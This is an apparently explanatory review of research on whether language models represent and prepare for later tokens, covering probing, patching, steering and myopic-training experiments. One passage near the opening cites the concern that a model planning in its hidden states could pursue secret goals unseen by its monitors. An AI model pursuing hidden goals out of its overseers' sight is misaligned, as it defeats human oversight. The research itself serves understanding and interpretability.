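# Do pretrained language models plan ahead? Evidence on lookahead, world models and what the planning is for

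## What would it mean for a next-token predictor to look ahead?

A language model is a system that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on very large models of this kind. Their basic training consists only of predicting what comes next, over an enormous amount of text. Yet the text these models write often stays coherent over long passages, and researchers have found that a model's internal state at one word can carry information about words several steps away. Whether this amounts to planning, and what the planning would be for, are separate questions. Readers cannot settle either from the finished text, because a well-written sentence looks the same whether or not anything inside the model represented its ending in advance.

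The question also matters in practice. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model able to plan without writing its plan down could pursue secret goals without the people and programs that monitor its output noticing.

### Predicting, training and writing

The pieces of text are tokens, each a word or part of a word. In English, most tokens correspond fairly closely to words. In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe an illustrative model that continues the opening "so long and thanks for". It gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word and "the" 0.33, with the remaining probability spread over the rest of the vocabulary.

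They compare training to a guessing game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described around 1950. One player picks a passage and the other guesses it piece by piece, hearing the right answer after each miss. In pretraining, the model guesses each token, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the true token a little more probable. The result is a base model. Developers usually train it further, on instructions and with reinforcement learning, so the assistants people talk to have been trained on more than next-token prediction.

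The penalty for one guess, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. A probability of 0.44 costs about 0.8 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. For a whole text w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, the loss adds up the penalties at every position t:

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

Jurafsky and Martin divide the sum by the number of tokens, which doesn't affect which model does better on a given text. Each term scores only the guess about the next token. But the same weights produce all the guesses, and training lowers the total. A change to the weights that makes one guess slightly worse and ten later guesses better is therefore an improvement by this measure. This makes it possible for a model to learn to compute something early because it will help later. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call this pre-caching in *Do language models plan ahead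 for future tokens?* Some newer methods reward anticipation directly. *LightMTP* (2026) describes one that adds predictions of more distant tokens to the training objective.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which can use what they compute at one token to help predict later ones. A transformer passes each token through a series of layers, and after every layer it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for that token's position. This vector is called the hidden state, or the residual stream, because each layer adds its result to a running total. The feedforward part of each layer works on each position separately, while the attention part reads from the hidden states at other positions. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) describe attention as moving information from one token's stream into another's. In a left-to-right model, attention can't read from later positions,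 so the hidden state at the tenth token depends only on the first ten tokens, but every later position can use what the model computed at the tenth.

Any "future information" in a hidden state comes from the tokens the model has already read. If the hidden state at token ten carries information about token fifteen, that is because the first ten tokens make some fifteenth tokens more likely than others, and the model has computed something that reflects this. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) makes the general point that a hidden state cannot contain knowledge that was absent from the input, so researchers need to find out how the model represents and organises what the input implies, and whether it then uses the result. Lookahead is the neutral word for such information, because it does not imply a plan.

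When a model writes, software picks a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If the first word is awkward, the model has to continue from it. During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the human author's actual words, whatever it guessed at earlier positions. This is called teacher forcing, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) treats it and step-by-step writing as two distinct modes of next-token prediction. A model in pretraining can gain by anticipating the text, but its guesses never change the text it has to predict.

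### Reading hidden states and changing them

Most of the evidence comes from three tools. The first is the probe, a small separate model that researchers train to read some property from hidden states. They run the language model on many texts, save the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, label each state with, say, the word that appeared five tokens later, and train the probe to predict that label. Then they test the probe on new texts. They usually choose a linear probe, which does little more than take weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state, to limit how much the probe can compute itself. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in a readable form, but this doesn't show that the language model uses it.

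Probes can also succeed for trivial reasons. Sion probed for the path that a model had not chosen in small symbolic worlds, and found that identifying the chosen path could be enough to identify the other by elimination. Failure is also weak evidence, because it applies only to one probe, one dataset and one place in the network.

In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts that lead to different outputs. During the first run, they replace the hidden state at one layer and position with the hidden state from the second run, then let the computation continue. If the output shifts towards that of the second prompt, something in the replaced state can affect the output, but this alone cannot establish that the model normally relies on the same route. The patched run combines states from two different prompts, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions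 on neural networks* (2025) reports that interventions commonly produce internal states outside the range that the model reaches by itself. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews work reporting that a patch can also change the output through a pathway that is otherwise inactive, although researchers dispute how often this happens.

Activation steering adds a vector to a hidden state instead of replacing it. The vector is often a difference between average hidden states. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) take the average hidden state at the end of lines with one rhyme sound, subtract the average for lines with another, multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it at a single token. If steering works, it shows that later computation responds to this direction, but not that the model would have used that direction without the intervention.

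### Four claims

With these tools in hand, "the model looks ahead" comes apart into four claims of rising strength.

1. Information about later tokens is readable from earlier hidden states.
2. That information causes the later token to appear.
3. It also shapes the tokens in between, so that they lead up to the later one.
4. All this serves some end other than accurate prediction.

It is easy to confuse one with the next. Sion divides them slightly differently, into having future-directed content, computing with it and letting it guide a choice, and insists that each needs its own evidence.

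Hanna and Ameisen found that a probe can read information from a model's hidden states even when that information has little effect on what the model writes. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. Probes on the last token of the prompt could often predict which of four animals would appear. For Meta's Llama-3 8B, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at almost every layer, on a scale that runs to 1. An earlier study had counted successful probing of this kind as planning. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced that token's hidden states at every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other prompt's animal appeared less than 10% of the time in every model they tested, and in most cases the animal did not change.

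This is strong evidence that the last token of the prompt did not hold the decision. It is weaker evidence that no decision existed anywhere, because the patch left the rest of the prompt unchanged and later positions could still read from it. But Hanna and Ameisen have a second reason for doubt. The words before the animal were generic, and "small, curious" could describe almost any creature, so the sentence showed no sign of preparation for a fox in particular.

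The same gap appears with units larger than words. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, trained probes to predict the type of event that would come next in a story, then steered along a probe's direction for changes in the relations between characters. In the model OLMo, strong steering raised or lowered the share of such events as intended. In Gemma, probes predicted the next event about as well, but a pilot with 30 stories per condition found no comparable control, so the probe scores did not indicate which model would respond to steering. A different layer or steering strength might have worked better in Gemma.

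The claim about ends is harder to establish, because good prediction can require everything in the first three claims. Someone guessing the words of a poem does better by working out the coming rhyme, and better still by working out how the poet will lead up to it. A model that does the same need not have any end beyond predicting well. Evidence of another end would be cases where an internal plan shifts the output away from the most accurate prediction in a consistent direction. Probing, patching and steering experiments measure this only if researchers design them to.

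### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans if it holds a representation of a token or concept that meets two causal conditions. The first, forward planning, is that the representation causes the model to produce that token or concept at least two tokens later, which excludes ordinary next-token prediction. The second, backward planning, is that the representation also causes the model to produce a context that "licenses" the later token, meaning one into which the token fits. A representation that a probe can read but that has no effect on the model's output meets neither condition.

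Maar and colleagues define the same two terms less strictly. Forward planning means creating representations that "encode properties of goal token(s) at later positions", and backward planning means using those representations to generate the tokens in between. Only *successful* planning requires that the representations cause the later token and that the tokens in between make it more likely. If a model represents a word early but the representation has no effect on whether the word appears, Maar and colleagues could therefore count it as unsuccessful planning, whereas Hanna and Ameisen would not count it as planning.

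This matters less for the experiments than one might fear, because Maar and colleagues want evidence of success in both directions before they credit a model with implicit planning, their term for planning in hidden states rather than in written-out text. It matters more for reading the literature, because "forward planning" can mean a readable state in one paper and a cause in another. It seems better to keep the causal sense, since "lookahead" already covers the rest.

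Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) offer a third definition, and a test for it, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They look for a feature (a direction in the hidden state that stands for one identifiable thing) associated with a particular future token. They subtract it early and let the model continue writing. They count the model as planning only if the subtraction changes the very next token, changes at least one token between that one and the target, and removes the target from the output. If the feature matters only right before the target, they call it improvisation. The test is strict about the next token but rather loose about the tokens in between, since the ones that change need not have been leading to the target. They also keep a "can't say" category for cases where the target already appears in the prompt or where steering reduces the output to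 nonsense. That seems wise, since nonsense will usually lack the target whether or not the model was planning.

Two small cases from Hanna and Ameisen show what the causal conditions rule out. In the first, a model prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on the hidden state at 2 could probably predict the next several numbers, but the model doesn't need a plan to produce them, because it can get 6 from 4 without having represented 6 in advance. In the second, a model prints the same token forever, which makes its future output even easier to predict but involves even less planning. Maar and colleagues' bare definition of forward planning might count the first case as planning, unless the word "goal" is read strictly.

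The other case is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model that has processed the text up to "Texas" may already hold a representation of "Austin". If deleting that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, the representation is a cause of the later token, and the model meets the condition for forward planning. It meets the condition for backward planning only if the representation also helps to produce the "is" in between. That word would fit "Dallas" as well as "Austin", and a model that couldn't name the capital would still write it.

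A test for backward planning needs words leading up to the target that would change if the target were different. A single word can be enough, because "an" fits before "accountant" but not before "doctor". In the best-known test case, the rhyming couplet, a model has most of a line to prepare for the line's last word.

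## How much about later tokens can be read from a model's hidden states?

Ordinary prose constrains word choice less strictly than rhyme does, but earlier words still narrow down what can come several words later. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied how much of the later text a model has worked out in advance. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. They took a single hidden state, from one layer at one token, and tried to use it to recover the next four tokens the model would write.

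One of their examples is the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J continues with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to lead to "New", because that is the next token. It is less obvious whether the same state also contains anything about "York".

### One to four tokens ahead

Pal and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probe. One maps the hidden state directly to a score for each of the 50,400 tokens in the vocabulary. The other predicts the final layer's hidden state at a later position, and GPT-J's output step converts that state into a token.

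They also used activation patching, replacing the hidden state at the last token of an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", with the one from "in". They then checked whether GPT-J wrote "New York City". An ordinary phrase may not reveal all the information in the hidden state, so for each layer they also trained a prompt made of ten vectors instead of words. Training adjusts the vectors so that GPT-J reproduces the original continuation as often as possible after the transplant.

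The table shows how often, in per cent, each method's first guess matched the token that GPT-J itself wrote, at whichever layer worked best.

| Method in *Future Lens* | Next token | 2 ahead | 3 ahead | 4 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe to vocabulary | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Linear probe to later hidden state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Transplant into a fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
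| Transplant into a learned prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Bigram model (no hidden state) | – | 20.1 | – | – |

The paper's headline figure of 48% is the learned prompt's accuracy at two tokens ahead. The baseline is the 20.1% accuracy of the bigram model, which uses only counts of how often one token follows another in a large collection of text.

The learned prompt does about as well at four tokens as at two, and the fixed prompts even improve, because Pal and colleagues appended the real tokens in between. When GPT-J had to produce the fourth token, it had the transplanted state and the first three tokens of the true continuation, and those three tokens are often enough to predict the fourth. So these scores don't measure what the hidden state contains on its own. The linear probes use only the hidden state, and their accuracy drops from nearly 30% at two tokens to about 15% at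 four. At two tokens they beat the bigram model by seven to nine points. The paper has no bigram score for the longer distances, so it is hard to say how much of that 15% comes from anything more than predicting common words.

Some of the 48% could come from GPT-J's general knowledge of phrases rather than from the transplanted hidden state. To get the second token, the researchers appended the first one, "New" in the example. This adds little information, since the hidden state nearly always yields the first token anyway, but it lets GPT-J run "New" through all its layers, and its weights already encode that "York" often follows. A tighter control would use the learned prompt and the appended token with no transplanted state. The bigram model is a crude substitute for that control because it predicts text much less accurately than GPT-J.

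Still, the transplants suggest that information about later tokens is easiest to recover from the middle layers, where the learned prompts worked best, whereas the immediate next token was easiest to recover at the last layer. In the prompt "Marty McFly from", the hidden states at "from" gave places such as Australia or Boston in the early layers, and by layer 25 the recovered continuation was "Back to the Future".

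### Easy text and fair baselines

A probe can score well on text that is predictable well beyond the next token, such as a software licence, a list of dates or a stock phrase, even if the model has computed nothing about later tokens. With a licence, the probe only has to detect from the hidden state that the text is a licence, because it has learned from its own training examples which token tends to come four positions later in licences. Common tokens also raise scores, because many studies count a probe as right if the true token is among its top five predictions. A probe that always predicts the comma, the full stop, "the" and two other common tokens will get a fair score on almost any English text.

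*Future Lens* tested 1,000 positions, all of them places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours easy text. At two tokens ahead, the learned prompt's accuracy was 26% where GPT-J had given its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% where that probability was above 90%. Average accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many near-certain passages the test includes. Multi-token names, at least, don't explain the accuracy, since the method did slightly worse on them.

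A fair baseline gets everything the probe gets except the hidden state. At minimum, it should use word frequencies. A stricter baseline would be a small model trained on the same examples to predict the token several steps ahead from the last few words. The probe's improvement over this baseline is a reasonable estimate of what the language model has computed about later tokens. The baseline has to stay small because the hidden state comes only from the preceding text, so a powerful enough predictor could match any probe by using that text alone.

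In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared linear probes with a word-frequency baseline. They had three models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, the large mixed text collection on which GPT-J was trained. They then trained the probes to predict tokens at various distances ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than the baseline at any layer of any model. The same kind of probe did far better on couplets, where the rhyme word also came about eight tokens after the line break.

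The eight-token limit applies to these probes, and the models may well represent more. Ma and Rui's 200 test passages contain about 21,000 tokens, so the 1,000 training passages should contain roughly 100,000. A linear probe from Qwen3-32B's hidden state to its vocabulary has nearly 780 million weights, so with this little training data it could easily miss information that the hidden state contains.

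Using a fixed distance is also a problem. Nainani and colleagues note that in this line of work the designer of the probe chooses the distance. If a model had already determined the last word of its sentence, the distance to that word would vary from sentence to sentence, and a probe for the token exactly eight steps away would mostly be testing for other words.

Other studies of token prediction also find that probes can read only a short way ahead. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed models during chain-of-thought reasoning, the working a model writes out before its answer. In a Qwen model that they had trained on their twelve tasks, the probe's five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally declined from there out to eight. The exceptions were puzzles whose working follows a fixed pattern,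 which again makes later tokens easy to guess. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes probes given the hidden states from every layer and every earlier position of a small model that had learned an artificial grammar with 32 tokens. The probes clearly beat random guessing only for the next token, and the paper calls the results inconclusive.

Later tokens are much easier to read when the next token depends on them. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applies the *Future Lens* method at the point where a model chooses between "a" and "an". In late layers, the word after the article was among the probe's five best guesses about 90% of the time, far more often than at matched random positions. A model can't reliably choose the right article without some information about the following word, so training that rewarded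 a hidden state only for predicting the next token would still put such information into it. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* suggests that in ordinary text, too, little of the readable information about future tokens comes from pre-caching.

### Attributes of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, moved from single tokens to whole responses. They trained probes to predict six things from the hidden states at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything:

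- the length of the response
- the number of steps in a maths solution
- which animal would appear in a one-sentence continuation of a story
- which option the model would pick in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth

The study tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2), each as a base model and as a chat version. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, so they could do somewhat more computation of their own than a linear probe can. The predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones in the chat versions and more weakly in the base models. The probes for the other four attributes beat random guessing in both versions, and also did so, with lower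 accuracy, on a second dataset of the same kind as their training data. Within each model family, the responses of larger models were easier to predict.

Dong and colleagues count this as planning, although they leave open whether the representations influence what the model writes. However, any reader can infer a good deal about an answer from its prompt. Almost anyone would give a long reply to "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" A probe that picks up the type of question can therefore predict the reply's length even if the model hasn't planned that length. This makes random guessing a weak baseline, and a simple predictor that sees the text of the prompt would be a better one.

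They also had the models write the most probable token at every step. Each prompt then has exactly one response, so the prompt in principle determines every fact about the response. If a model samples tokens according to their probabilities, the same prompt can lead to an owl one time and a rabbit the next. The hidden state at the end of the prompt is identical both times, so a probe on it could at most recover the probability of each animal, not determine which one would appear. Dong and colleagues suggest training probes on such distributions but leave it to later work.

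Xu and colleagues show how a length probe can succeed even if the model hasn't planned ahead. In one of their tasks, Parity, the model has to determine whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Models go through the digits one at a time, so a longer sequence means longer working. Early hidden states predicted the length of the working well, but a model that had only registered the length of the input would give the same result. In another task, Cycle, the model has to find out whether two points in a network are connected, and the length of the working depends on the path between them. That path isn't obvious from the input, and the length probes did poorly on this task.

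Parity is also a good test for information about the final answer, because a rough impression of the sequence doesn't help predict it. The probe gave the right answer a probability of about 0.5, which is chance, until the model had counted the last digit. Right after that, the probability rose to 0.97 in the model that Xu and colleagues had trained and to 0.94 in the standard Qwen3-32B. On questions of common sense and general knowledge, probes could often read something about the answer from the first few tokens of the working, but the answers they read were less accurate than those the model gave directly, without working. These early answers look more like first guesses than the result of reasoning already carried out. This also makes the multiple-choice result of Dong and colleagues less surprising, because their questions for that task came from two common-sense datasets. A model that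 could answer such a question immediately may well have a candidate answer in its hidden state before it starts to explain.

### Why a readable animal need not be a planned one

Of the six tasks, predicting the animal in a story comes closest to testing what people would ordinarily call a plan. Dong and colleagues kept only responses that mentioned exactly one animal, somewhere after the first two words. They kept the four most common animals for each model and balanced the classes, so random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Probe accuracy was high at the start of the response, dropped in the middle and recovered shortly before the animal appeared. They interpret this as the model starting with a global plan, then choosing words locally, then returning to the plan.

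They enlarged their dataset with hidden states from partway through the responses, a few tokens before the animal, where the task may be easier. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment using only the last token of the prompt and got similar scores for Llama-3-8B, which removes this concern for at least that model. Results for the other models they tried, all from the Qwen3 family, were more mixed, with two scoring near 0.6 and the rest below 0.5.

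The patching test changed the animal to any other animal in fewer than 30% of cases. Some of the few matches with the other prompt's animal were probably luck, because the data had only four common animals.

A probe can read the animal from a hidden state that has little effect on it if the probe and the model both rely on the same clue in the prompt. Suppose the story opens in a park. The hidden state at the end of the prompt probably carries some trace of the setting, and a probe can use this to guess the animal, since squirrels are more likely in parks than whales are. When the model gets to the animal, perhaps fifteen tokens later, it can attend directly to the word "park" in the opening sentence. Swapping the hidden state at the end of the prompt doesn't change that word, so the model still writes "squirrel". In this account, the model didn't choose the squirrel in advance.

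This is only one possible account, and the evidence for it is weakest for Llama-3-8B, which responded to the patch more than the other models did. Llama-3-8B also matters most because it is the only model that both studies examined. Hanna and Ameisen note that several features in different places might jointly determine the animal, so researchers might have to change all of them to see a strong effect. But the burden of proof seems to lie with those who claim there is a plan, and so far they have shown only that a probe can read the animal. Similarly, in couplets, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme at the line break in many models but could change it there in only Gemma-3-27B.

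### The next paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a whole upcoming paragraph from the hidden states at the blank line before it. Their main model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. In one method, they transplanted these hidden states into a copy of the model that had seen only a blank line, and let the copy write. In the other, they trained a linear map from the hidden states to a vector that a separate program, SONAR, can turn back into text.

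They scored the results by similarity to the real paragraph, and their baselines make the scores easy to interpret:

| What the writer had to go on | Similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Transplanted hidden states | 0.43 |
| The paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 |
| The full preceding text | 0.82 |

So the hidden states at the blank line provided about as much information about the paragraph as its first five tokens would, and most of that information was about subject matter. In ratings by another language model, 76% of the linear map's paragraphs were at least in a related field, but only 3% shared moderately specific details with the original, compared with 15% for the transplants. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to recover an outline of the entire response from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, they got little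 beyond the general subject.

The subject alone could come from the text so far. A hidden state in the middle of an article on coral reefs presumably reflects coral reefs, and the next paragraph will probably be about them too. A baseline given no information about the article doesn't have this advantage. A further experiment, on Gemma-2-9B, comes closer to a fair test because it put two unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, in consecutive paragraphs. Over 20 such pairs, text generated from hidden states just before the blank line between the paragraphs had a similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph. The similarity rose to 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 just after it.

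Pochinkov and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that the model prepares each paragraph only on reaching it. The low score before the break may partly reflect the method, since a copy given a hidden state from the middle of a sentence will tend to continue that sentence, whatever else the state contains. The jump at the blank line is harder to dismiss, because the previous paragraph gave no hint of the new topic. But the model needs the new topic at that point anyway, to write the first word of the next paragraph.

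## Why would next-token training reward preparing for later tokens, and how much does it?

At the blank line between two paragraphs, knowing the new topic helps a model predict the next token and the fifty after it. The model could therefore learn to represent the topic there even if training rewarded the computation at that position only for predicting the next token. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* calls this information breadcrumbs, because the model computes it for the next token and it happens to help with later ones too. The alternative is pre-caching, in which the model computes information for the sake of later tokens, even though it may be useless for the next one.

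Probes can't distinguish the two, so Wu, Morris and Levine trained models in a way that doesn't reward pre-caching and measured how much worse those models predicted text.

### How a later mistake changes an earlier computation

Training adjusts each weight using the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the loss. The total loss L is the sum of the penalties for the guesses at each position, ℓ₁ at position 1, ℓ₂ at position 2, and so on. It isn't obvious how a bad guess at position 3 could lead training to change what the model computes at position 1, where the task was only to guess the second token.

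To work this out, Wu and colleagues pretend that each position has its own copy of the weights, θ₁ at position 1, θ₂ at position 2 and θ₃ at position 3. The penalty ℓ₃ then depends on all three copies, because attention at position 3 reads the hidden states that the first two produced. It doesn't depend on any θ₄, because attention cannot read from later positions. For a text with three positions, the effects form a triangle:

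| Weights that change | Effect on ℓ₁ | Effect on ℓ₂ | Effect on ℓ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | immediate guess | later guess | later guess |
| θ₂ | none | immediate guess | later guess |
| θ₃ | none | none | immediate guess |

A real model has one set of weights, θ, and uses it at every position. Changing θ changes all the copies at once, so by the chain rule the gradient is the sum of all the entries in the triangle:

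∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, for all j ≥ i

Here i is the position whose computation changes and j is the position whose penalty changes as a result. The diagonal terms, where j equals i, reward computation that helps with the immediate guess. The off-diagonal terms, where j is greater than i, reward computation at position i that lowers the penalty at position j, whether or not it helps at i. These terms encourage pre-caching. They don't require foresight, because the training algorithm has the whole text. If the guess at position 40 is worse because position 12 didn't compute something, the gradient adjusts the weights so that positions like 12 are more likely to compute it in other texts.

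This signal travels back through the hidden states that attention reads. It doesn't pass through the model's choice of tokens, because the training text is fixed. Whether a model also has reason to influence later tokens is therefore a separate question.

Wu and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient at saved checkpoints of Pythia-410M, an open model. The diagonal part, which trains each position to predict its own next token, was consistently larger than the off-diagonal part, which trains it to prepare for later tokens. This was true even though a text of 64 tokens has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones. Presumably most earlier positions make little difference to any particular later prediction.

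The two kinds of term need not conflict, since a model with unlimited capacity could compute everything useful for both the next token and later ones. A comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 forum post, gives a simple example of the trade-off that limited capacity creates. One component summarizes an input, and two others use the summary to make an easy prediction and a hard one. If the summary has to be small, training will fill most of it with information for the hard prediction, making the easy one slightly worse. The post itself applies the same reasoning to language models, which should use most of their computation for later tokens when the next one is easy.

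### Training without the reward

Myopic training keeps only the diagonal of the triangle. The model runs as usual, and attention still reads from earlier positions. But when the prediction at position 3 is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts only what the model does at position 3 and treats the hidden states at positions 1 and 2 as fixed.

It takes some care to define what this training aims for, because a real model uses the same weights everywhere. Simply minimising the penalty at position 3 would bring pre-caching back, since the best way to lower that penalty may be to change what happens at position 1. The definition therefore holds the past fixed. Weights θ̃ are myopic if choosing θ = θ̃ minimises

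Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

where θ applies at position i and θ̃ applies at every position before it. In other words, given the hidden states that these weights produce for the past, no other weights would make better immediate guesses. The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary one.

Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training reaches such weights under certain conditions, including a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. The reported gaps are therefore estimates from pairs of training runs, and either run may have missed the best possible model of its kind.

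A small gap could also hide a lot of pre-caching. Without preparation, later guesses get worse, but immediate guesses get better, because the model can devote everything to them. The gap is the difference between these two effects, and they could both be large and nearly cancel. To check for this, Wu and colleagues define the local myopia bonus. They take an ordinary trained model with weights θ*, leave its earlier hidden states as they are, and find how much other weights could improve the current guess:

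bonus = maximum over θ of Σᵢ [ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*) − ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ)]

A large bonus would mean that the ordinary model gives up a lot of next-token accuracy in order to prepare for later tokens.

### A task that needs early work

Before turning to language, Wu and colleagues built an artificial task in which pre-caching should help a great deal. Each position n receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. When the switch is 0, the model has to output xₙ. When it is 1, the model has to output a sum of sines of earlier inputs. The real task uses the last ten inputs, but a version with two works the same way:

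yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) if zₙ = 1, and yₙ = xₙ if zₙ = 0

Suppose x₁ is 0.5, x₂ is −0.2 and the switch at position 3 is 1. The right answer at position 3 is sin(−2) + sin(5), which is about −0.91 − 0.96, or −1.87. Computing −0.96 at position 1 doesn't help there, because the answer at a position never includes the sine of that position's own input. But if the first layer computes −0.96 at position 1 and −0.91 at position 2, the second layer at position 3 only has to fetch the two numbers and add them. The off-diagonal term ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₁ rewards computing −0.96 at position 1 for use at position 3.

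A myopic model gets no reward for computing those sines early, so its second layer has to fetch 0.5 and −0.2 and then compute both sines in one step. With ten earlier inputs, it has to compute ten sines in that step, which is much harder for a small network.

They trained two-layer models on the full task for several values of p. The losses below measure numerical error, divided by p to make the rows comparable. A model that always outputs zero would score 1.26.

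| Probability p that the switch is 1 | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0074 | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 |

At p = 0.3, the ordinary model is almost perfect, with a loss of 0.003, while the myopic model's loss is 1.03, not much better than always answering zero. Perhaps more surprisingly, the ordinary model still learned to compute the sine of each input at p = 0.01 (bottom row), where there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need it. It learned this because computing the sine has little downside and occasionally helps a lot.

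Linear probes confirmed how the ordinary model does this. After the first layer, the hidden state at each position contained the sine of that position's input but not the sines of earlier inputs. The sines of the ten earlier inputs appeared after the second layer. A linear probe could not have computed the sines itself, because the inputs have almost no linear relationship to their sines.

Multiplication is a less artificial example. Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 small architecture (124 million parameters) to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. Ordinary and myopic training both gave near-perfect results when the first number had up to three digits. For a four-digit number times an eight-digit one, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%.

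Wu and colleagues also padded five-digit numbers with zeros to a length of ten. Predicting a padding zero is trivial, so an ordinary model can use those positions to work on the product. Padding raised its accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers to 99%. The myopic model's accuracy on the same pairs fell from 39% to 5%. Its training did not reward useful work at the padding positions, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the longer input made the relevant digits harder to find.

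### How much preparation ordinary text rewards

These tasks show that transformers learn to pre-cache when it pays enough. To find out how much it pays in language, Wu and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million passages from MS MARCO, a dataset built from web searches, with each passage cut to 64 tokens. The losses on new text were:

| Model | Loss per token |
|---|---|
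| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| New model that reads the ordinary model's earlier hidden states | 3.26 |
| Model with no access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model typically gives the right token a probability about 11% lower than the ordinary model does. Access to earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so about 94% of the benefit of context remains when training doesn't reward any position for helping later ones. Most of the information that GPT-2 uses from earlier tokens at this size could therefore be breadcrumbs.

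The gap also depends on the position in the text. On long excerpts from books, the myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the start of each sequence, where it has little earlier text to use and can devote its computation to the next token. It fell behind as the preceding text got longer. This would be expected if the ordinary model uses some of its early computation to prepare for later tokens, which improves its predictions only further into the text.

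The third row gives a local bonus of 0.02. This estimate comes from a second model trained to make the next-token predictions while the ordinary model, with its weights frozen, supplied all the earlier hidden states. The second model had no need to prepare for later tokens, but it did only slightly better than the ordinary model. This makes it unlikely that preparation does large harm to next-token predictions that a large benefit cancels out. However, a small bonus doesn't show that the ordinary model prepares little, because a model with spare capacity may be able to prepare without making its next-token predictions much worse.

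The gap seems to grow with model size. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They give no figures in the text, but their plot shows the gap widening steadily from the 70-million-parameter model up, and they describe pre-caching as no longer negligible at 2.8 billion.

Training the larger models from scratch would have taken far more data, so Wu and colleagues started from public checkpoints pretrained in the ordinary way and continued with either ordinary or myopic training on about 640 million tokens. The myopic models therefore began with whatever pre-caching the checkpoints had already learned. Some of it may have remained, which would make the measured gap between the ordinary and myopic models too small. But a large model may need more than 640 million tokens to adapt fully to myopic training, which would make the gap too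 big. It is hard to know which effect is stronger, or whether that changes with model size.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports an experiment that seems to avoid this problem. Its author and others at Conjecture, an AI safety company, trained four ordinary and four myopic models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, apparently from scratch, and tuned the training settings separately for each architecture. Myopic training reduced performance very little at 117 million parameters and more as the models grew. The post gives no numbers, and the author warns against treating the experiments as strong evidence. Still, the small drop at 117 million parameters fits the GPT-2 result, and the larger drops in larger models fit the trend in the Pythia results.

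Pythia 2.8B seems to be the largest model with a reported myopic-training result. It is tiny by 2026 standards, so the size of the gap in current models is unknown. Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret, because everything they compute at a position is for predicting the next token. If the gap keeps growing with model size, myopic training will hurt performance more in larger models, where people would most want those benefits.

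### What sharing one hidden state costs

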